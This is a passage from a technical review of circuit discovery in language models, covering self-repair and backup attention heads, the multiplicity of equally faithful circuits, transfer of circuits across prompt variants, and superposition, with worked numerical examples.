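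### The first evidence of backups

Wang and colleagues discovered backups when they ablated all three Name Movers at once to check for similar heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the right name to the output, and Wang and colleagues called the eight with the strongest direct influence "Backup Name Movers".

Before the ablation, four of these eight heads closely resemble Name Movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work without them.

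McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how each later layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer changed.

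Ablating an attention layer in a language model often made a later attention layer contribute more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which often push the top answer down, also pushed it down less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it might have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

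McGrath and colleagues also give a simple model of why an ablation alone can't distinguish the two responses. Suppose a component contributes 3. If a later component always subtracts whatever the first one adds, the total is 0 with or without the first component. If the later component instead adds 3 only when the first is missing, the total is always 3. Ablating the first component changes nothing in either case, but the first component normally affects the output only in the second case.

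### How much gets repaired, and why

Both of these studies used a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the ablated head's direct contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

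Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relationship to the effect of ablation.

Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. The first is the normalisation step at the end of the model, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head often makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution gets larger. If *S* is the divisor before ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it,

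change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × (original logit) + (*S*/*S*′) × (change in the head's contribution)

If the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the 0.5 lost from the head, without any other component responding.

Rushing and Nanda put this effect at about 30%, which they treat as a rough indication. They sometimes describe the figure as a share of the head's direct contribution and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. The results also depend on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio *S*/*S*′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens when they used values from other text, and on all tokens when they used zeros.

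The other cause is called *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of the cases tested. But the important neurons change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that partly cancelled out.

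These findings mainly affect whether components near the threshold are included in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so those few may stay in a circuit even when their measured effects are greatly reduced. If self-repair hides 70% of each effect, a component that contributes 1 will score 0.3 and still pass a threshold of 0.2, but one that contributes 0.5 will score 0.15 and fail. Self-repair can also change how components rank if it hides a larger share of some effects than others.

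### Finding backups by ablating twice

Since a backup may do little until another component fails, an obvious way to find it is to ablate that component first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this idea into a score. For each candidate head *u*, and a set *S* of important heads that the researcher has already chosen,

growth = (size of *u*'s ablation effect after removing *S*) − (size of *u*'s ablation effect in the intact model)

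The size of an effect is how far the ablation moves the model's predictions over all tokens, so measuring it doesn't require a correct answer. The change in *u*'s effect combines all of *u*'s interactions with members of *S*, including those in groups of three or more, so a researcher can detect these interactions without testing every group separately. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

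Gong and colleagues also proved that scores computed on the intact model can't always be used to identify a backup. They constructed a case in which an idle backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect. Any score based only on these quantities must be equal for the two, even though the backup becomes important once *S* is removed.

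They tested the method on the IOI circuit, with the three Name Movers as *S*. Ablating these heads alone lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations did in total.

| Score used to rank the other 141 heads | Chance that a known backup ranks above another head |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact model | 60% |
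| EAP-IG in the intact model | 58% |
| Best method tested in the intact model | 67% |
| Size of ablation effect after removing the Name Movers | 76% |
| Growth in ablation effect | 94% |

When Gong and colleagues instead began by removing sets of three other heads that did similar damage and came from similar depths, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the original figure from 94% to 98%, so rescaling doesn't explain the backups in this circuit.

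The comparison somewhat favours Gong and colleagues' method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the Name Movers and seeing which heads took over. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. After ablating the Name Movers, Gong and colleagues held the known backups at their outputs from the intact model so that they couldn't respond to the ablation, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they did the same to the eight heads with the highest growth, and by 0.27 with eight random heads.

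They also measured Wang and colleagues' incompleteness for one choice of *K*, the three Name Movers. A circuit without backups scored 0.47, and adding the eight highest-growth heads reduced this to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. The evidence was weaker elsewhere. Growth was positively related to measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation across the twelve was only 0.12.

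### A backup that switches on, or a counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most self-repair occurs because later components always oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal weakens the opposition, so a component can appear to compensate without changing how it works. In their account, this is simpler than the mechanism the word "backup" suggests, in which a component switches on when another fails.

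They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons instead of removing it. A "dose", λ, of 1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 puts it halfway between. If *E* is a later unit's contribution to the right verdict, their proposed law is

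*E*(λ) = baseline + γλ

A counterweight has a negative slope γ. For a backup that switches on at some point, the line should instead be flat and then rise.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the units' contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could respond followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses Ahmad and colleagues checked in the true-or-false task, much less than Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate for ordinary text.

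This account helps explain why self-repair varies so much. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on one statement and 1 on its opposite. The halfway point is 2, so setting the neuron to 2 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the signal further towards the wrong answer than the opposite statement would. The same intervention might give a very different dose for another pair of statements. Researchers who use zero ablation are therefore averaging over interventions of different strengths.

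The evidence doesn't rule out switches. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over many prompts, and averaging sharp switches that turn on at different points can produce what looks like a straight line. They also chose units associated with words such as "true" and "false", and studied only two tasks. Gong and colleagues describe the backups on IOI as dormant, but their results also suggest a graded response. The eight backups together contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation and 1.68 after the Name Movers were ablated, and their response grew as more Name Movers were removed.

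### Repair in larger models

The amount of repair may also depend on a model's size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided it into three parts on the IOI task:

repair = (reduced suppression) + (net response of other components) + (normalisation)

Some heads suppress a name the model is about to predict by lowering its logit, as the Negative Name Movers do. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name produced 0.97 of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from other components, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

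Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They compared them at the point where the ablated heads' lost contribution was 0.5, because the top heads contribute different amounts in different models. The smallest model repaired about 0.55, leaving its logit difference slightly higher than before ablation, while the largest repaired only about 0.12. One reason is that the smallest model normally suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits and the largest by only 0.2, so the largest has much less suppression to release.

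If this holds for other tasks, single ablations may be less misleading in large models than in GPT-2 small, where researchers have studied backups most closely. Net repair also declined with model size when Gupta and colleagues compressed the models, either by storing the retrieval heads' weights less precisely or by pruning heads. But these results all come from one task. They also describe *net* repair, so some components in the largest model could still compensate while others make the damage worse, and Gupta and colleagues found that selected backup responses still protected the answer at every size.

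### Whether an idle backup belongs in the circuit

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies it to neural networks, using a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either would have broken the bottle on its own, the breakage is *overdetermined*. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, her throw *preempts* his. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. If a cause must be necessary for its effect, then her throw didn't cause the breakage, which seems wrong.

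An OR gate with two active senders is a case of overdetermination, while an idle backup is a case of preemption. Mueller expects preemption to be easier to study, because researchers can find the main component by ablating it and then look for the backup. This works only if the backup compensates partially, since under full compensation ablating the main component would not change the output. Researchers would then need other evidence to find the main component, such as its direct contribution.

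Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that the effects of multiple causes in these models usually add together. Yavuz's nearly additive groups of neurons are consistent with that view. Chen, Yang and colleagues' OR edges are possible counterexamples, but many could be only partly redundant because they depend on a threshold.

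One response to the puzzle is to hold part of the situation fixed, which a theory by Halpern and Pearl allows. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues that this theory doesn't always separate preemption from overdetermination correctly, and that what counts as overdetermination depends on which theory of causation we accept.

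Gong and colleagues' experiment applies the same reasoning to a model. Ablating the Name Movers alone reduced performance by 0.28, but ablating them while holding the backups at their normal outputs reduced it by 0.85. The 0.85 drop is a better measure of what the Name Movers do in the intact model, while the 0.28 drop is a better estimate of the effect of removing them.

Whether to include an idle backup therefore depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. The backup doesn't help explain why the model produced "Mary" on a particular run if it did nothing on that run. But a circuit that leaves it out will give the wrong prediction about what the model would do after someone edits or disables part of it. Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the circuit to match the model after ablations, so a complete circuit has to include backups.

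The Backup Name Movers aren't a clean example of an idle component, because they already contributed 0.57, about a fifth of the logit difference, before ablation. Rushing and Nanda also report that these heads sometimes move names on ordinary text. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backup heads began moving names, which suggests that both groups respond to a shared signal. Calling the backup heads either "in" or "out" hides that their contribution roughly triples when the Name Movers are gone, so it would be better to record their contribution under both conditions.

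### Parts that matter only to other parts

A circuit can also leave out components that have no backup. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them and survives by ducking. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but it would be odd to say the boulder saved the hiker. Similarly, component A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while ablating A leaves the output unchanged. Scoring components only by their effect on the output will then miss A.

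Mueller found missing parts in a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study had identified the circuit, which included a learned feature that helped predict the next number. Such features are patterns of activity extracted by a separately trained network. The circuit showed nothing feeding into this feature, but when Mueller measured effects on the feature's activity instead of on the model's answer, a chain of earlier features appeared. Some detected individual numbers, others sequences of numbers, and still others increasing sequences.

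Including every such influence would make a circuit too large to understand. Some of the features Mueller found probably reflected quirks of the data, such as citation numbers in square brackets, and Mueller recommends more varied inputs to filter these out. Treating effects as graded doesn't solve the problem either, because A's effect on the output can be close to zero even when its effect on B is large.

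### An order for the checks

Researchers can start with inexpensive checks and use the results to decide where to look more closely:

1. Ablate the whole circuit. If the model still performs the task, the circuit is missing something. If it fails, the circuit could still be incomplete, so continue.
2. Score each component by both noising and denoising, and keep the two scores separate. Investigate any component that scores highly on either, including those outside the circuit.
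3. Ablate the most important components together, one functional group at a time, and rescore everything else. Compare the results with those from ablating unrelated components that do similar damage.
4. Repeat the ablation with the final normalisation held fixed, and then with the components that responded held at their normal outputs. This shows how much of the recovery comes from each.
5. Search for sets of circuit components whose removal affects the circuit and the model differently. For 26 heads, adding one head at a time and trying every remaining head at each step takes at most 351 comparisons.
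6. For important components inside the circuit, measure what affects *their* activity as well as what affects the output.
7. Repeat the main tests with another replacement value and a more varied set of prompts, since a component that looks idle on one template may be active on another.

The search in step 5 can still miss a group of components that matter only when all of them are removed. If it finds no large discrepancy, researchers should say how many sets they tried and how they chose them, rather than call the circuit complete.

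## Checking whether a different circuit would do as well

Even if a circuit passes all the tests so far, other circuits might pass them too. To count these alternatives exactly, researchers would have to test every possible circuit. Nobody can do this for a language model, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did it for networks with only a few neurons.

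### Counting every explanation in a tiny network

In one study, researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They then ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

For each of these circuits, they also counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we treat any value above 0.25 as "on", but AND if we set the threshold at 0.75. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

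Méloux and colleagues got a similar result working in the other direction, from algorithms to neurons. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm's would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

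The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer, although the decline stopped at about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate how many different circuits there are. Méloux and colleagues didn't require a circuit to be minimal, so a perfect circuit with one harmless connection added counts as another perfect circuit. XOR also has only four inputs, so different sub-networks can easily get them all right in different ways. The ambiguity about gates is harder to dismiss, because "this neuron computes OR" and "this neuron computes AND" are different claims about the same neuron.

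Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't solve the problem, because they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also question whether a unique explanation is necessary. Having several explanations that work equally well is fine for predicting or controlling a network, but not for learning which algorithm it runs.

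### Two circuits for the same task

Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, the method that trains an on-off switch for every edge, and added a penalty for reusing edges from circuits it had already found:

loss = task error + *λ*ₛ × size + *λ*꜀ × incompleteness + *λ*ₒ × overlap

overlap = (1 / |*E*|) × sum of *σ*(*l*ₑ) over the edges *e* in earlier circuits

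Here |*E*| is the number of edges in the model and each *λ* sets the weight of a penalty. Training adjusts a number *l*ₑ for each edge, and *σ* converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the edge is likely to stay on. The search can still reuse an edge, but only if the edge helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

For the IOI task, the method produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each got every example right with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that were in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, though Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% as close to chance. On eight other tasks, the method found pairs of circuits with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%, all with accuracy above 91%.

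The low overlap depends on the penalty. Without it, two runs with different random starting values gave IOI circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. Overlap was also higher when Chen and colleagues counted components instead of edges. By that measure, the two nearly disjoint IOI circuits overlapped by 64.2%, so the circuits mostly connect the same components in different ways.

They also ran the search 20 times with the penalty. The first two circuits shared 213 edges, but all 20 shared only 11. Across the 20 runs, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit. Average accuracy stayed at 99.6%.

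Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a core. However, the common set had shrunk to 11 edges by the sixteenth run and lost none in the last four. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and would cover about 14,300 edges between them, nearly twice as many as the real circuits did. By the last run, 83% of the new circuit's edges had appeared in an earlier one. The search can therefore produce quite different circuits, but it draws on a limited pool of edges and selected a few of them in every run.

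### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues next looked for the smallest working circuit within those 11 edges, which got more than 90% of IOI examples right on their own. They found a path of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%:

token encoding → first MLP block → head 10.7 → output

Researchers number layers from zero, so head 10.7 is in the eleventh layer. The path enters the head only through its "value" input, which supplies the information the head copies. Nothing in the circuit reaches the head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends.

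This path's right answer is surprising because Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the logit of the right name in the intact model. Zero ablation probably explains the result. With no input to its queries and keys, the head can't distinguish between tokens, so it should attend equally to every token so far. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to would then lower the logit of "John" twice as much.

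Suppose the sentence has 15 tokens and the head would subtract 1 from a name's logit if it gave that name all its attention. If it instead attends equally to every token, "John" loses 2/15 and "Mary" loses 1/15, which puts "Mary" ahead by 1/15 before the final normalisation. An accuracy metric would count this as correct, even though the circuit would be solving the task by counting names, using a head that works against the right answer in the intact model.

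Researchers could check this explanation with a sentence that mentions Mary a second time. Both names would then appear twice, so the three-edge circuit should do no better than chance. When Wang and colleagues tried such prompts, the intact model still gave the right name a higher probability on 77% of them.

Removing the three edges from the otherwise intact model had a strange effect.

| Core edges removed | IOI accuracy |
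|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

These numbers don't fit a model that relies on the path, because breaking any one link should then do as much damage as breaking all three. They also don't fit a model that has another route to the answer, because breaking a second link should then do no further damage. It is especially hard to see why the edge into head 10.7 matters so much after the head's edge to the output is broken, since the head can then act only through a few later components. At 31% accuracy, the model also prefers the wrong name on most prompts. Other researchers should reproduce this pattern before anyone draws conclusions from it about how GPT-2 small does the task.

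Chen and colleagues argue that even the three edges together are dispensable, but removing all three from the circuits they had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that prohibited the edges found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the full IOI task. The search succeeded when they split the prompts by the order of the names and looked for a separate circuit for each half. This split makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit can then succeed by position alone, without detecting which name repeats.

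### Why many circuits might have to exist

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that many circuits should exist for the same task. They assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the output on each prompt and that these contributions approximately add up. Finding two equivalent circuits then means finding two sets of edges whose contributions have nearly the same sum.

Suppose 20 edges each contribute between 0 and 1 to the logit difference on one prompt, and a circuit keeps 10 of them. There are 184,756 such circuits, and their totals all lie between 0 and 10. Rounded to the nearest 0.01, these totals can take only 1,001 values, so at least 185 circuits must have the same rounded total.

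In general, two circuits of *s* edges must nearly match if

(number of ways to choose *s* edges from *E*) > (2*sB*/*δ* + 1)^*D*

where *B* is the largest contribution any edge can make, *δ* is the width of the rounding, and *D* is the number of outputs the circuits have to match. A stricter version of this condition guarantees that two matching circuits also have a low overlap. If their small differences from the model can't overturn the model's lead for the right answer, they get the same accuracy.

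The difficulty is that the exponent *D* grows with every prompt. In the small example, a second prompt raises the number of possible pairs of totals to about a million. This is more than the number of circuits, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Chen and colleagues don't apply the condition to a real model, but we can. Their proof gives each component a single edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges. The number of possible circuits is largest when *s* is 78, at about 6 × 10⁴⁵. If we assume no edge contributes more than 1 in either direction, round to the nearest 0.1, and track only the logit difference, the guarantee holds for at most 14 prompts. For circuits of 1,158 edges in the full graph of about 32,500, the limit would be about 500 prompts. If we had to match the logits of every token in the vocabulary, the guarantee would fail even for one prompt.

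Matching circuits could still be common, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Prompts from the same template probably produce similar contributions, which would make matches much more common than in the worst case. But the proof doesn't show that matching circuits must exist in GPT-2 small.

Two circuits can also match each other without matching the full model. In the small example, the 185 circuits might all have a total of 3 when the full model's total is 12. Chen and colleagues separately assume that each circuit stays close to the full model, although this is much of what a proof of faithfulness would need to show.

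### Stricter tests leave less freedom

Different circuits can pass the same test partly because the test ignores some of what the model does. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times from different starting values. When they trained it only to prefer the right answer, all runs shared 35 edges, about 11% of an average circuit. When they trained it to match the model's whole probability distribution, all runs shared 226 edges, or about 45%. They suggest that the stricter objective keeps edges that preserve the general output and have little to do with the task. If so, the more varied circuits also leave out more of what the model does.

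The replacement value also affects how much the circuit varies between runs. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times, changing the order in which it examined the heads in each layer. With replacement values from corrupted prompts, 174 edges appeared in every run, about half of an average circuit. With zeros, the circuits were six times larger, and only about 14% of an average circuit appeared in every run.

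Chen and colleagues say that their alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike the backups in the Hydra effect. Their experiments don't establish this, because a circuit that works when everything else is set to zero may work differently, or not at all, when everything else is running. The completeness test on the two IOI circuits suggests otherwise. Removing the smaller circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to about 46%. If the larger circuit worked independently in the intact model, we'd expect accuracy to stay high, unless that circuit depends on the 96 shared edges.

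### Different circuits that work alike

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges perform different computations. They used a copying task in which the prompt lists five random words and a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The words came from four bands based on how often they appeared in the training data, with a mixed condition as a control. The researchers ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each condition for each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

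Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which could suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently. To find out, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions. They added edges specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the edges' own band)

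A score near 1 means the added edges help equally regardless of the words, while a score near 0 means they help only with the band they came from.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

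In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". In all five models, the gains equal the full difference between the common edges and the full circuit, so the added edges may have included everything outside the common set, not just the edges unique to one band. Even so, the result would show that a circuit from one band works nearly as well on the others.

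Repeated runs on the same band gave similar results. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, but each circuit did about as well on the other runs' data as on its own. Of the edges unique to one band, 87% to 93% appeared in just one run.

Finding no difference between circuits is convincing only if the test can detect a difference when there is one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the copying rule depended on attention heads and the memorised rule on MLP blocks. The same circuit-finding procedure found clearly different circuits for the two rules, with an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule. Transfer efficiency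 was −0.06, so the edges for one rule didn't help with the other.

They also copied the residual stream from one prompt into another, both within a band and across bands. In all models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied stream at least 94% of the time in both cases. This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism, because the swaps worked best in the last few layers, where the stream may already contain the finished answer.

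The results also held on a smaller test of subject-verb agreement, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%. But both tasks vary only word frequency. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so the test would not detect it if two bands used the same edge at different positions.

### When the prompts change

A new sample of prompts for the same task can produce a different circuit. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found this for EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They also found that rephrasing the prompts could change the circuit dramatically.

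*Demystifying Variance* examines both effects. To measure the effect of resampling, it compares the circuits found with four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. Conductance often gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG, so part of the variation between circuits came from the scoring method, not the model.

The effect of rephrasing was harder to remove. The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups according to their templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and the greater-than task, and in Pythia-160M. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the same task in endless ways.

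However, they mainly compared edges and scores, and the copying experiments show that circuits with different edges can still work alike. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits transfer between versions of a task. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the grammar, difficulty or subject matter, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version, made up of 5% of the model's edges. They compared 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

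| Result | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other version | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one of the two circuits works on the other version | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit works on the other version | 7 | 0.45 |

One task listed objects in boxes and asked what a particular box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

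The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the same task. The 86 results in which only one circuit transferred are ambiguous, because that circuit may contain the other version's mechanism along with something extra. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Rai and colleagues' circuits were all the same size, at 5% of the edges, but a harder version of the task could need more.

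Overlap poorly predicted whether circuits would transfer. Pairs that transferred in both directions had almost the same median overlap as pairs that transferred in only one.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a single faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task had 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found using a mix of both sets of prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Of the combined circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

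Averaging scores over a dataset can therefore merge mechanisms without lowering faithfulness. Rai and colleagues instead propose scoring the edges separately for each prompt, clustering prompts with similar scores, and finding one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which is sensible because prompts that the model handles in the same way can still have different scores.

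### One mechanism, several, or a spread-out computation

When researchers find several circuits for one behaviour, there are three plausible explanations:

- **Noisy search.** The model has one mechanism, and each run finds most of it along with some interchangeable or irrelevant edges.
- **Parallel mechanisms.** The model has two or more mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, either on the same prompts or on different ones.
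- **A spread-out computation.** Many parts of the model each contribute a little, and any large enough selection of them is an adequate summary.

The toy models from the start of this reference suggest that building hybrids of working circuits could tell the last two apart. In the model with two interchangeable pairs, each pair is a working circuit, but a hybrid with one component from each pair produces nothing. In the model with 80 equal contributors, any 70 are enough, so a hybrid of two working circuits also works if it has 70 components. In a real network, researchers would have to swap whole paths between circuits, since a path with a missing edge may carry nothing.

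| Test | Noisy search | Parallel mechanisms on the same prompts | Spread-out computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search many times | A common core remains | Circuits fall into a few distinct groups | Overlap varies, with no core and no groups |
| Build a hybrid of two circuits | Works if it contains the core | Fails | Works if it is large enough |
| Remove one circuit from the model | The behaviour fails | The behaviour survives | The behaviour weakens in proportion to what was removed |
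| Remove both circuits | No worse than removing one | The behaviour fails | The behaviour weakens further |

Researchers should use the logit difference for these tests rather than accuracy, which can make a gradual decline look like a sudden failure. They should also replace components' values with those from similar prompts, to avoid creating shortcuts like the one that probably explains the three-edge circuit. If the mechanisms handle different prompts, removing one should hurt performance only on the prompts it handles, and its circuit should not transfer to the others.

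Noisy search best explains the results on the copying task, because most runs share a core that accounts for nearly all of the effect, and circuits transfer almost perfectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that the model could still have parallel mechanisms, and say that ruling them out would require ablating several circuits together. Rai and colleagues' seven failed pairs are better explained by separate mechanisms for different prompts. Yavuz's disjoint sets of neurons have nearly additive effects, which looks more like a distributed computation, at least within the groups of 12 Yavuz tested.

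The evidence for IOI is the least settled. The 11 edges that appear in every circuit suggest a core, but zero ablation may have made them look more important than they are in the intact model. Researchers could use the two nearly disjoint circuits to help decide the question. In separate tests, they could remove the 1,062 edges found only in the smaller circuit, the 1,193 edges found only in the larger one, and both sets at once. If the logit difference barely changes when either set is removed but falls sharply when both are, that would be good evidence of two parallel mechanisms. If each removal instead lowers the logit difference and the losses add up, the two circuits are more likely to be different samples of one spread-out computation.

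## Changing the units or retraining the model to get sharper boundaries

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons, which are parts of the transformer's architecture. The concepts a model has learned may not line up with those parts. If they don't, a mechanism with a clear boundary could look spread out because researchers are describing it in the wrong units. Some researchers have therefore looked for better units, and others have retrained models so that each behaviour uses fewer parts.

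### Superposition

*Superposition* means representing more concepts in a layer than it has neurons. Each concept gets a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the directions are nearly at right angles.

For example, two neurons can represent five concepts as directions 72° apart on a plane, where the neurons' activity is a point. The next layer reads a concept by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's direction. If one concept is active at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. If the next layer ignores readings up to 0.31, it detects only the active concept. But if two concepts that aren't neighbours are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19 and the concept between them has a reading of 0.62, so the next layer misses both active concepts and detects the one between them.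 Superposition therefore works best when concepts seldom occur together.

It could also make a compact mechanism look spread out. Suppose the concept "the subject is plural" adds 4 to the logit of "are" relative to "is", and its direction is spread equally across 100 neurons. Each neuron then adds 0.04, so ranking the neurons gives no natural cutoff, as in the earlier toy model with 80 equal contributors. If we could use concepts as units, the circuit would have one component with a contribution of 4.

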